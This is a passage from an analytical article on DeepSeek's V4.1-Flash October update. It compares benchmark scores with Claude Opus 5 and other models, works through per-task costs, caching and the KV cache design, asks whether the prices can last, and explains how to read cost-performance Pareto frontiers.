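- NL2Repo-Bench gives an agent a written specification and an empty folder and asks for a complete, installable Python library.
- ProgramBench gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and asks it to write a program that behaves the same way.

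Opus 5 also leads on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across more than 100 subjects. DeepSeek reports the version without tools, in which the model can't search the web or run code. The table's visual tests include ZeroBench, whose puzzles were meant to be too hard for the models of early 2025, and Chartography. Surge AI, which makes Chartography, says on its *DAYJOB* page that models must interpret specialized charts such as survival curves, candlestick charts and contour maps.

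### How large the gaps are

The scores below come from DeepSeek's model card. They cover all four benchmarks where the new model leads Opus 5 and two of the seven where it trails.

| Benchmark | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Claude Opus 5 | Difference | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 77.0% | 74.0% | +3.0 | 1,580 |
| Automation-Bench | 60.5% | 50.3% | +10.2 | 180 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 35.4% | 28.6% | +6.8 | 360 |
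| Apex Bench | 72.1% | 65.8% | +6.3 | 410 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.3% | 51.8% | −9.5 | 210 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.6% | 56.3% | −13.7 | 100 |

The last column helps show whether a difference could be due to chance. It gives roughly how many tasks would make the difference equal to its 95% margin of error, if each model attempted each task once and either passed or failed. The numbers come from the earlier sample-size formula without the 0.84, which represented an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DeepSWE therefore needs about half the 3,200 tasks calculated there. Partial credit, repeated runs and task-by-task comparison would each reduce the number needed.

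DeepSWE is the headline result, but its difference is the smallest of the six and needs by far the most tasks to confirm. Automation-Bench would be stronger evidence for the new model if it has more than about 180 tasks. The most certain result in the table is Opus 5's lead of almost 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error on that difference is only about ±2.7 points, so the choice of questions can't explain it.

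Humanity's Last Exam without tools also leaves less room for differences in the test setup, because the model answers questions without an agent harness. On the agent benchmarks, the harness could matter as much as the model. Changing the harness moved the September version's DeepSWE score by nearly nine points, which is more than the new model's lead on Agents' Last Exam or Apex Bench. As with DeepSWE, it is unclear whether each rival ran in a comparable harness on these tests.

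All the scores in the table were measured at the model's most expensive setting. The vLLM guide, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, says that DeepSeek's published numbers use a reasoning effort of 100 and allow at least 256,000 tokens of output. vLLM defaults to an effort of 50, so someone who runs the model there without changing the default will probably see lower scores.

### Why coding tests fall on both sides

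Opus 5 leads V4.1-Flash on Terminal-Bench 4.0, NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench, which all involve a lot of programming, so it is too simple to describe the DeepSeek model as good at code and weak at knowledge. The Next Web gave a similar summary when the September version came out, saying that it rivaled Opus 5 on coding but trailed on hard reasoning. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam fits that summary, and the October update hasn't closed it.

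The coding tests differ in where the agent starts. In DeepSWE, it enters a working project, with a structure to follow, similar features to imitate and existing tests to run. In NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench, it has to design the whole program, and a poor early decision about how to divide up the code can cause trouble in everything built on it. The new model may be better at extending a design than at creating one.

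DeepSeek's July table, which NVIDIA reproduces, shows the same contrast between an earlier pair of models from the same companies. That month's V4-Flash trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 3.6 points on DeepSWE (54.4% against 58.0%) but by 15.5 on NL2Repo (54.2% against 69.7%). This makes the contrast less likely to be an accident of the October test.

The July table also shows that the new post-training that month raised V4-Flash's DeepSWE score from 7.3% in the April preview to 54.4%, but its NL2Repo score only from 39.4% to 54.2%. Differences in scoring could explain much of this gap, even if DeepSeek's training doesn't concentrate on work like DeepSWE's. NL2Repo-Bench gives credit for the share of tests passed, while a DeepSWE attempt fails if any test fails. A model that gets most of each task right can therefore do reasonably well on NL2Repo-Bench and still score close to zero on DeepSWE, then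 improve sharply on DeepSWE once it fixes its last few mistakes.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 doesn't fit the explanation about starting points. Its agents often work with existing files and software, yet the new model still trails by 9.5 points. The reason may be that its tasks vary more than DeepSWE's, nearly all of which involve adding a new feature. Training aimed at adding features would help less on a broader test. This is conjecture, because DeepSeek hasn't published what it trained the model on.

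The gap between two models also depends on the version of the test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the July model scored 82.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 85.0%. Both models solved most of that test, which left little room for a larger difference. The wider gap on version 4.0 doesn't mean that DeepSeek has fallen further behind, because that version is harder and has more room to separate models, and the comparison there is with Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8.

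A cleaner experiment would have both models build the same features in the same harness, once inside an existing project and once from an empty folder. If the new model did worse than the other only in the empty folder, the starting point would be the likely cause.

For a customer, the cause matters less than how closely each test matches the work they plan to do. DeepSWE is the closest of these tests to adding features to an existing program. NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench are closer to the "wish-driven programming" that DeepSeek advertises, and Opus 5 scores higher on both in DeepSeek's own table.

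凤凰网 tried to reproduce one of the announced projects, the 3D Forbidden City. The model took 37 minutes, longer than GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. 凤凰网 liked the colors and design, but the model built a single palace instead of the complex in the reference image, and one gate disappeared when seen from behind. The other models' attempts also had bugs. Each model ran in its maker's harness at the default setting, so the result is weak evidence of how the new model would do at full effort.

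### What rose in five weeks

The comparison with the September version is more favorable. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 score rose the most, by 11.1 points, from 31.2% to 42.3%. ProgramBench rose by 8.8 points, and Humanity's Last Exam by 5.8, from 36.8% to 42.6%. DeepSWE, the benchmark in the headlines, rose by only 2.8 points, and ZeroBench by about 2.

Gains in points can be misleading because a model that already solves three quarters of a test has less left to gain. Another way to measure progress is the share of earlier failures that the update removed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the failure rate fell from 68.8% to 57.7%, a reduction of 16%. The reduction was 11% on DeepSWE and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, although the gain in points on DeepSWE was half that on Humanity's Last Exam.

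All ten scores rose, which is unlikely to be luck. If the update had made no difference and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of ten rises would be about one in a thousand. That calculation assumes DeepSeek didn't choose this version, or these benchmarks, because of how the scores came out. ARC Prize, an organization that runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, provides some outside support. Its leaderboard covers three tests. The new version matched the September version's 94.5% on the first, but rose from 72.9% to 78.1% on the second and from 3.26% to 5.81% on the third. DeepSeek's announcement didn't feature these tests, so the improvement in reasoning isn't limited to the benchmarks the company chose to publish.

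The scores aren't enough to determine which change in training caused the gains. The rise on ProgramBench fits DeepSeek's account of reinforcement learning for building whole projects, but the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose more, and most of its tasks are not of that kind. Speed could have contributed, because earlier versions of Terminal-Bench set time limits, and a faster model runs out of time less often. If version 4.0 has similar limits, some of the 11 points may come from attempts that the September version would have completed with a few more minutes. A customer without a deadline would then see a smaller improvement.

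The model can improve a lot on a task and still not be strong at it. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose more than any other in the table, but it still fails more than half of the benchmark and remains well behind Opus 5.

### How the choice of headline changes the picture

In September, Franzen (2026) had already announced "benchmarks eclipsing GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5" in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. On DeepSWE, the September version led Opus 5 by 0.2 points, about a quarter of one task. The article's summary includes a more cautious assessment, that early outside evidence pointed to good performance for the price "rather than a clean intelligence lead".

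The October coverage has a similar problem. The headline of Rockweew's article (2026) on the Brazilian site TecStudio puts the model ahead of OpenAI's on one coding benchmark. This is true of DeepSWE, but the headline misnames the rival, which should be GPT-5.6 Sol. The summary beneath it extends the claim to Opus 5 and to coding "benchmarks" in the plural. Of the four benchmarks where the model leads, only DeepSWE is clearly a coding test, and Opus 5 is ahead on three other coding tests.

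The same table would have supported a headline that DeepSeek's model trails Opus 5 by almost ten points at command-line work, or that it leads by ten at automating office tasks. All of these headlines would report DeepSeek's figures accurately, but they would give readers very different ideas of the model. TechNode avoided this problem by comparing the model with its predecessor, describing "stronger coding and agent capabilities". The table supports that comparison much better than a ranking against rivals.

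Counting wins doesn't solve the problem either, because the four-to-seven count depends on which eleven tests DeepSeek included, and replacing a few could reverse it. Still, DeepSeek published seven results on which its model loses to Opus 5, which suggests that it didn't choose the tests only to flatter the model. Readers can also look at the tests selected by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The index in its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, Humanity's Last Exam and a version of AutomationBench, but not DeepSWE.

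The choice of rivals also matters more on some tests than on others. On DeepSWE, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scores only about a point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, so replacing one with the other would hardly change the comparison. On Surge AI's Chartography leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 71% and GPT-5.6 Sol 45%, both at maximum effort. The new DeepSeek model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon score about the same on DeepSWE, but on the third ARC test the DeepSeek model scores 5.81% and Gemini 4 Argon, which ARC Prize lists four days earlier, scores 97.46%.

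## Working out the cost per task

DeepSeek's other headline claim is that V4.1-Flash-1017 costs a fraction of what its rivals do. This gap is far too large to be chance, unlike the three-point lead in score. But the cost per task depends on prices, the number of tokens the model uses and how much of its input comes from the cache. A customer's values for these may differ from those behind DeepSeek's chart.

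### From tokens to a bill

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives the billing rule: the number of tokens times the price. Because new input, cached input and output have different prices, the average bill for a benchmark task is

cost per task = (1/A) · Σ (n·pₙ + c·p_c + o·pₒ)

Here n, c and o are the numbers of new input, cached input and output tokens in one attempt, in millions, and pₙ, p_c and pₒ are their prices per million tokens. The sum covers all A attempts, including the failures.

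DeepSeek's off-peak prices per million tokens, for both versions of V4.1-Flash, are $0.15 for new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output. Peak prices are double. Peak hours are 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which is 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing. Office hours in New York and San Francisco are always off-peak, but in summer the second peak period runs from 8 a.m. to noon in Berlin.

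Take an invented coding task that uses 5 million tokens of cached input, 0.2 million of new input and 0.1 million of output. Off-peak, it costs

5 × $0.003 + 0.2 × $0.15 + 0.1 × $0.60 = $0.015 + $0.030 + $0.060 = $0.105

At peak, the same task costs $0.21. The table compares this with what rivals would charge for the same number of tokens at the list prices Franzen reported in September.

| Model | Cached input, per million | New input, per million | Output, per million | Invented task |
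|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.105 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.21 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $3.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $6.00 |

At these prices, Claude Opus 5 costs 57 times as much as V4.1-Flash off-peak and 29 times as much at peak. The ratio also depends on the mix of tokens, because Opus 5's price is 33 times V4.1-Flash's off-peak price for new input, 42 times for output and 167 times for cached input. The gap is therefore widest for tasks that reuse a lot of text.

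Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, and a cheap model that needs three times as many loses much of its advantage. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models, measured actual bills for the September version of V4.1-Flash. On Vibe Code Bench, one of its coding benchmarks, V4.1-Flash cost $0.41 per task and Kimi K3 cost $17.59, about 43 times as much, for almost the same score. The difference in list prices alone could produce that ratio, so it doesn't show which model used fewer tokens, but it does confirm that the price gap carries over to real bills.

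The formula covers only the cost of the model. If an agent searches the web, the searches may cost extra. DeepSeek charges $0.75 per 1,000 calls, so a hundred searches would add $0.075 to the cost of the invented task, which is more than its output costs at off-peak prices. DeepSWE attempts have no internet access, so they don't incur this charge.

### Why caching matters so much

Without caching, all 5.2 million input tokens in the invented task would be billed as new, and the off-peak bill would be $0.84 instead of $0.105. Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, repeated text grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 5,700 tokens of new input, such as the contents of a file, and 2,900 tokens of output. After 35 steps, the conversation is only about 300,000 tokens long, but the model has received 5.3 million input tokens, of which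 5.1 million are repeats. These totals almost exactly match the invented task. If the agent takes 70 steps, new input and output double, while repeated text quadruples to about 20.7 million tokens. The bill without caching would also roughly quadruple, to $3.29, while the bill with caching would rise from $0.105 to $0.24.

A provider can reuse its processing of an earlier request only if the new request begins with exactly the same text. This works when a harness adds each step to the end of the conversation. If the harness shortens or rewrites earlier parts to save space, the provider has to process everything after the first change again at full price.

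Even a modest drop in the share of input that comes from the cache is expensive. These are the off-peak bills for the invented task, with the same 5.2 million tokens of input and 0.1 million of output:

| Share of input from the cache | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| 99% | $0.083 |
| 96% (the invented task) | $0.105 |
| 90% | $0.15 |
| 80% | $0.23 |
| 50% | $0.46 |
| 0% | $0.84 |

If the share of input read from the cache falls from 96% to 90%, DeepSeek's bill rises by 45% but Opus 5's by only 24%. This is because DeepSeek charges a fiftieth as much for cached input as for new input, while its rivals charge a tenth. A customer whose harness makes poor use of the cache will therefore save less with DeepSeek than the list prices suggest.

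### How V4.1-Flash makes the cache smaller

The provider stores the KV cache, which holds the keys and values, sets of numbers that the model computes for each token and uses when processing later tokens. The cache occupies fast memory while the model is working and goes to slower storage between requests. A smaller cache lets one server handle more conversations at once, takes up less disk space, and is faster to transfer.

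In a conventional model, every layer stores its own keys and values. V4.1-Flash has 38 layers that can attend to the whole conversation, but they share four sets of keys and values. The first half of the network has three sets, each serving six layers, and all 20 layers of the second half use one set. In the first half, the model also merges every two tokens into one entry. It stores most of the numbers in about four bits each, while the previous generation used eight for the main part of the cache.

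*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the result as 890 bytes per token, which follows from the design. One entry holds 512 numbers for the main cache and 128 for an index that helps the model find relevant text. At four bits each, plus scaling factors, these numbers take 356 bytes. The three sets in the first half each need half an entry per token, and the set in the second half needs a whole one, for a total of 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes. The 300,000-token conversation from the invented task therefore needs about 270 megabytes, compared with roughly 1.1 gigabytes in V4-Flash.

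DeepSeek saved further disk space by no longer storing on disk the small separate cache that each layer keeps for the most recent 128 tokens. In the V4 models, copies of these caches made up nearly half of what DeepSeek stored on disk, although they were rarely useful for more than a few minutes. DeepSeek now keeps them in memory for those few minutes and, if one is missing later, rebuilds it approximately by processing the last 128 tokens again. The main cache stays in storage for at least 72 hours, so a developer can usually resume yesterday's session at the cached price.

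The approximation might occasionally make the model's answers worse. DeepSeek found a negligible effect in its own tests but acknowledges that the effect could differ in cases it didn't test.

DeepSeek also promotes the model's division into two halves, an encoder and a decoder. This division saves nearly half the computation needed to process new input, but it doesn't save storage. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) calculates that a general model of this type needs as large a cache as an ordinary one with the same number of layers. The low price of cached input comes from the sharing and compression instead.

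DeepSeek's remark that cached input is often a large part of an agent's cost fits its rivals' prices better than its own. Cached input makes up 42% of the invented task's cost at the rivals' prices in the table, but only 14% at V4.1-Flash's prices, where output makes up 57%. Customers of this model could therefore save more from the shorter outputs that DeepSeek advertises in the October version than from a further cut in the price of cached input.

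### What DeepSeek's chart leaves open

One user estimated from DeepSeek's chart that the new model costs under $0.20 per DeepSWE task at the highest effort. DeepSeek did not say, in the caption or the text of the announcement, whether it used peak or off-peak prices, or what share of the input came from the cache.

The cost per task could differ by a factor of two depending only on whether peak or off-peak prices apply. If $0.20 is the off-peak cost, the same task costs $0.40 at peak. If $0.20 is the peak cost, the task costs $0.10 off-peak. Running an agent around the clock all week would include 35 peak hours out of 168 and cost about 21% more on average than the off-peak price.

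The effect of the cache is harder to bound. DeepSeek presumably tested with a harness that adds to the end of the conversation and on servers where the cache worked well, so its share of cached input may be close to the highest a customer could get. DeepSeek could settle both questions by publishing the average number of tokens of each type, since anyone could then apply the prices they pay.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. mini-swe-agent's *DeepSeek V4 Flash SWE-bench Verified Trajectories* (2026) ran the older V4-Flash on about ten coding tasks, which used between 125,000 and 1.34 million tokens each. A customer with only a few tasks could easily pay half or twice the average.

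### From attempts to solved tasks

Cost per task treats a failed attempt and a successful one alike. In the small V4-Flash test, failures were no cheaper: they used 519,000 tokens on average, and successes used 510,000. To find what a customer pays for each success, divide by the pass rate:

cost per solved task = cost per task / pass@1

At $0.20 per task and a 77% pass rate, V4.1-Flash-1017 costs $0.26 per solved task. A rival with a 74% pass rate costs $6.52 per task by outside measurements, which comes to $8.81 per solved task, about 34 times as much. The small difference in pass rates barely affects this ratio, since the rival's cost per task is already about 33 times as high.

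This calculation gives the average cost over a large batch of tasks. It doesn't give the cost of retrying one task until it succeeds, because the tasks left after the first attempt tend to be harder, and the model may never solve some of them.

It also assumes that finding out which attempts succeeded costs nothing. On a benchmark, hidden tests do this automatically. At work, somebody usually has to read the patch and try it. If that takes ten minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, each attempt costs $10 more:

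| | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | $0.20 | $6.52 |
| Review per attempt | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Pass rate | 77% | 74% |
| Total cost per solved task | $13.25 | $22.32 |

The cost ratio falls from 34 to about 1.7. The cheaper model still saves $9 per solved task, which adds up over thousands of tasks. But "a thirtieth of the cost" covers only the model provider's bill, not the full cost of getting the work done.

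When review is the main expense, a low pass rate is costly because people spend time reviewing patches that don't work. With $10 of review, the cheaper model would still match the rival's total cost if its pass rate fell to 46%. With $50 of review (half an hour at $100 an hour), it would need 66%. So a much weaker model can save money only for customers whose work is easy to check.

These figures leave out the cost of a faulty patch that the reviewer misses. For important software, that cost could outweigh everything in the table.

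### Whether the prices can last

A provider's price can differ from its cost of serving, which is what it spends on chips, electricity, storage and staff to answer requests. A company may sell below cost to win customers, but such prices tend not to last. DeepSeek's price list doesn't show its costs, so the evidence on whether it sells below cost is indirect.

DeepSeek has both raised and lowered its prices for its small model this year. The older prices in the table below are for V4-Flash. Those in the first row are from DeepSeek's developer page, and those in the second row applied until V4.1-Flash launched.

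| Period | Cached input, per million | New input, per million | Output, per million | Invented task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 16 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.07 |
| 16 August to 10 September, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.145 |
| From 10 September, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.105 |

The August price increase doubled the cost of the invented task off-peak and quadrupled it at peak. September's cut reversed only part of that increase. However, Vals AI found that V4.1-Flash costs less per test than V4-Flash on most agent benchmarks, despite list prices "two to four times higher", because it needs far fewer tokens. That range fits a comparison of the new peak prices with those from before August.

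DeepSeek said on its launch page that the new model lets it serve more users at a lower cost, and that the September price cut passed on the savings. The pattern of the cuts supports this. The price of cached input fell by 57%, new input by 32% and output by 9%. This roughly follows the new design's savings, which are large for cached input, moderate for new input and small for output. A company that was subsidizing its prices would have had no particular reason to cut them in those proportions.

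Other companies' prices are better evidence, because anyone can run the open weights. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison on ModelIndex.ai, listed 31 providers of the September version on 8 October. The October version has the same design, so it should cost about the same to run per token. At the listed prices, the invented task costs $0.09 at DeepInfra, $0.10 at StreamLake, $0.14 at Novita, $0.21 at Fireworks and $0.33 at Alibaba.

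Several hosts charge about the same as DeepSeek, and many others charge no more than its peak price. It would be surprising if so many companies were all selling far below cost, since they have to pay for their hardware and have no obvious reason to subsidize a competitor's model. Some may still be losing money to attract customers. Merge's price list, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, marks DeepInfra's price as a 30% promotion, for instance. Hosts may also match DeepSeek's prices simply because customers can compare them.

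Hosts' prices vary most for cached input, from $0.003 to $0.044 per million tokens. Alibaba and Modal charge ten times DeepSeek's off-peak rate. Cheap caching requires a large storage system as well as the right model, which may be why some hosts can't match DeepSeek's price. Because cached prices vary so much, the advertised price for new input is a poor guide to what a task will cost. Relace had the lowest price for new input, at $0.018, but the invented task would cost $0.15 there, more than at DeepSeek off-peak.

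None of these hosts had to develop the model. Their prices suggest that DeepSeek can roughly cover the cost of answering requests, but they don't show that it earns enough to pay for research and training.

The main threat to the low prices is a shortage of computing capacity. If demand exceeds what DeepSeek's chips can handle, it has a reason to raise prices even if each request is cheap to run. This may already have happened in August. APIYI, a company that resells access to models, blamed that month's price increase on limits to how many requests DeepSeek could handle at once rather than the cost of each request. DeepSeek also charges double during Chinese working hours, which makes most sense if it is short of capacity then.

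DeepSeek's service failed from 8:11 a.m. to 1:04 p.m. Beijing time on 15 October, two days before the October update, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* (2026). The outage covered the entire morning peak. It was one of at least ten incidents this year, including a partial outage of about three hours on 15 September. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage* (2026) reports that some analysts suspected a lack of computing power, and Riley noted that experts quoted by Bloomberg did too.

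The outage is weak evidence of a shortage. DeepSeek didn't disclose the cause, but it promised to remove "single-point dependencies", meaning parts whose failure can bring down the whole service. That sounds more like a design fault than a lack of chips. The August price increase and the peak surcharge are stronger evidence that capacity is tight.

A further increase is therefore quite possible, and DeepSeek reserves the right to change its prices. But only an enormous increase would close the gap with the American models. If DeepSeek charged five times its current off-peak prices, the invented task would cost $0.53, still about a ninth of what the same tokens cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers could also move to another host, since the weights are public. Businesses that depend on the model should probably worry more about outages than about price, and a second host would help with both.

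## Reading the cost-performance curve

DeepSeek's chart plots score against cost, so unlike either number alone, it can show that one model is a better choice than another for every customer, however much they would pay for a higher score.

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both score and cost and better on one of them. A customer who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose a dominated model. The models that no other model in the comparison dominates make up the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Caixin's *DeepSeek发布新模型 称成为新的最优性价比模型* (2026) explains Pareto's original idea, an allocation of resources in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Similarly, a customer using a model on the frontier can get a higher score only by paying more.

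### Finding the frontier

To find the frontier, you can sort the models from cheapest to most expensive, with the higher score first if two cost the same. The frontier consists of each model that scores higher than every model above it in the list.

The table applies this rule to published DeepSWE figures. The figures for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, come from a copy of Datacurve's June leaderboard in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026).

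| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost relative to V4.1-Flash-1017 | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 77% | under $0.20 | 1 | Yes |
| September version | 74.3% | $0.43 | over 2 times | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | $6.52 | over 32 times | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 73% | $8.40 | over 42 times | No |
| Claude Fable 5, max effort | 70% | $21.63 | over 100 times | No |

V4.1-Flash-1017 has the highest score and the lowest cost, so it dominates the other four. But the figures come from different testers, and the $0.20 is an estimate read off DeepSeek's chart. That estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 for GPT-6 Astra to be cheaper. The three-point lead in score is much less certain, because it is smaller than the sampling error. If GPT-6 Astra would score a point higher than DeepSeek's model on a larger set of tasks, it belongs on the frontier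 too. It is safer to say that DeepSeek's model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra for a thirtieth of the cost.

The new version's cost advantage over the September version is less clear. If the new version's $0.20 is an off-peak cost and the September version's $0.43 comes from a test at peak prices, the new version would cost up to $0.40 at peak prices, and the saving could be as small as about 7%.

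If added to the table, a model that scores 79% would be on the frontier whether it cost $8 per task or $8,000, because nothing else there scores as high. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, at 79.0% in LLM Reference's list, is in this position. A place on the frontier therefore doesn't make a model a good buy. At $8 per task, the 79% model would cost $800 for a hundred tasks, compared with $20 for DeepSeek's, and would solve two more of them, at an extra $390 each.

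This is why Caixin's paraphrase of DeepSeek's "Pareto optimum" as the best value for money is misleading. A frontier usually includes several models, which can differ enormously in value. Caixin also reports that Zhipu, Alibaba's Qwen, StepFun and Xiaomi's MiMo have stressed Pareto optima or frontiers in recent launches. All of these companies could be right at once, as long as their models have different prices.

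### What the line between the points means

Charts usually join the frontier models with a line, and the shape of that line matters. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a useful example because it publishes the numbers behind its charts. Its page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists 33 results for agents on 50 coding tasks. Six of them are on the frontier under the sorting rule, excluding DeepSeek R1, which was the cheapest but solved none of the tasks.

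| Model | Score | Cost of all 50 tasks | Marked "Pareto optimal" by HAL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | $4.72 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 High | 44% | $65.31 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46% | $162.93 | No |
| o4-mini High | 50% | $248.46 | No |
| o4-mini Low | 54% | $259.20 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 High | 72% | $463.90 | Yes |

HAL marks only three of them, which fits a frontier made of straight lines. The sorting rule instead gives a stepped line, which stays flat from one model's cost to the next and then jumps. A customer whose budget falls between the costs of Haiku and GPT-5 Medium still gets Haiku's 44%.

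A straight line between two models is valid only if customers can mix them. Sending 24 of the 50 tasks, picked at random, to Sonnet and the other 26 to Haiku would cost about $257 and should solve about 57% of the tasks. That beats o4-mini Low, which solved 54% for $259. Mixing makes sense for a company with thousands of similar tasks, but it doesn't help someone with one task, who has to pick one model.

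A smooth curve through the points implies that an option is available at every cost along it, which usually isn't true between two different models. A curve is more reasonable for the effort settings of one model. V4.1-Flash accepts any effort from 1 to 100, so a tester could run the settings between two points and check whether the results fall on the curve.

Many cost charts use a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width. On such a chart, a straight line between two models overstates the score a customer would get by splitting tasks between them. If one model costs $0.10 per task and the other $10, then $1 is halfway between them on the axis. But a customer who spends an average of $1 per task can send only one task in eleven to the expensive model. The mix therefore gains about 9% of the difference in score, compared with 50% at that point on the line.

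Ties can also change which models are on the frontier. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes a model as on the frontier if no tracked model is both smarter and cheaper. In HAL's results, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 24%, but V3 cost more, at $11.77. Gemini isn't smarter, so V3 would count as a frontier model by that description, although nobody choosing on score and cost would prefer it to Gemini.

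### What DeepSeek plotted

DeepSeek's chart reportedly plots one point for V4.1-Flash-1017 at each of several effort levels, alongside rivals that include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model. So the chart seems to include at least one competitor that the benchmark table omits.

Distances along the cost axis depend on its scale, so it helps to check the scale before judging them by eye. On an axis that runs evenly from $0 to $20, the step from $0.20 to $0.43 takes up about 1% of the width, and the two DeepSeek versions would almost overlap. On a logarithmic axis from $0.10 to $10, the same step takes up 17%. A logarithmic axis therefore makes differences among cheap models visible, though an even axis better emphasizes how much the most expensive models cost.

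The scores of the American models are easier to check than their costs. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives DeepSWE v1.1 scores of 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Claude Opus 5, 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 69.9% for Claude Fable 5. The Opus 5 and Sol scores round to 74% and 73%, the figures in DeepSeek's table. This makes it more likely that DeepSeek copied whole percentages from Datacurve's leaderboard and didn't run those two models itself.

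### Better than September's model, or better than everyone's

DeepSeek calls the update a Pareto improvement on the September version, which is a claim about the two versions' cost-performance curves. A reader can test this by checking whether, for every effort setting of the September version, the new version has a setting that is better on cost or score and no worse on the other. If so, neither cost nor score gives anyone a reason to stay with the old version.

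Comparing the two versions at maximum effort isn't enough, because the September version scored nearly as high at settings between 60 and 80 with less than half the tokens. If the September version costs $0.43 at maximum effort, and output makes up 57% of the bill as in the invented task, halving the output alone would reduce the cost to about $0.31. Halving every type of token would reduce it to about $0.22.

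The new version still comes out ahead at under $0.20, provided that both costs use the same prices. If the $0.20 is off-peak and the $0.43 is peak, the new version at maximum effort could cost more than the September version at 70. It would score about three points higher, so neither would be better on both cost and score. The new version might still be better on both at a lower setting, but only the two full curves at the same prices can show that. The two points at maximum effort don't establish the claim, though it is plausible because DeepSeek kept its prices and reports higher scores with shorter outputs.

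The claim about the frontier of all models is easier to satisfy. To dominate V4.1-Flash-1017 at its highest effort, another model would have to score at least 77% and cost no more than about $0.20. LLM Reference gives no costs for the three models that had higher scores at the time (Muse Wonder Full, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon), but one of them would have to cost about one-thirtieth as much as GPT-6 Astra to remove DeepSeek's model from the frontier.

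A more expensive model can't displace DeepSeek's model from the cost-performance frontier, whatever it scores. Comparisons with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 make the savings look impressive, but they don't test whether DeepSeek's model is on the frontier. Comparisons with other cheap models do, especially at the lower end of DeepSeek's curve, where the scores are lower. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8%. If it costs less than a DeepSeek setting that scores 70%, it dominates that setting, even though the top of DeepSeek's curve remains on the frontier.

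### One harness or several

杨 and Caixin repeated DeepSeek's claim of an optimum in several harnesses, but the chart covers only mini-swe-v2. To support the broader claim, DeepSeek would have to run its model and the rival models in each harness, because the harness affects every model's score and token count.

If the new version lost as much as the September one did when DeepSeek switched from mini-SWE to OpenCode, it would score about 68%. It would then no longer dominate GPT-6 Astra, unless Astra also lost at least six points in OpenCode. DeepSeek's model would probably remain on the frontier anyway, because it is so cheap. So the claim that it is on the frontier may well be true in several harnesses, but it would be much less informative for customers there than with mini-swe-v2, where the model also has the highest score in the example.

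### Earlier curves

DeepSeek's September technical report had already related DeepSWE scores to effort and output tokens, which is close to a cost curve. Outsiders had been placing DeepSeek's models on cost-performance charts for some time. DeepSeek doesn't present this chart as its first of the kind.

HAL has plotted accuracy against token cost for models as old as DeepSeek V3 and R1, with a dashed line marking the frontier. Datacurve's June leaderboard charted DeepSWE score against average cost per task, nearly the same axes as DeepSeek's chart, and readers could switch the cost axis to output tokens or agent steps.

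Artificial Analysis plots its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, against cost per task. Simon Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) describes the chart on 31 July. It had a logarithmic cost axis from $0.02 to $3, a dotted "Pareto line" and a green box around the "most attractive quadrant". DeepSeek's July model scored about 50 points at about $0.028 per task, and models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much.

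DeepSeek's August price increase would have moved that point within weeks, without any change to the model. If the test used the same mix of tokens as the invented task, the cost would have risen from $0.028 to about $0.06 off-peak or $0.11 at peak.

Artificial Analysis' separate page for coding agents, *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, compares harnesses and reports cost and time per task. Its index weights three benchmarks equally, with three attempts per task. This makes it better evidence for a claim about several harnesses than a chart of one benchmark in one harness.

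### How a seller can move the frontier

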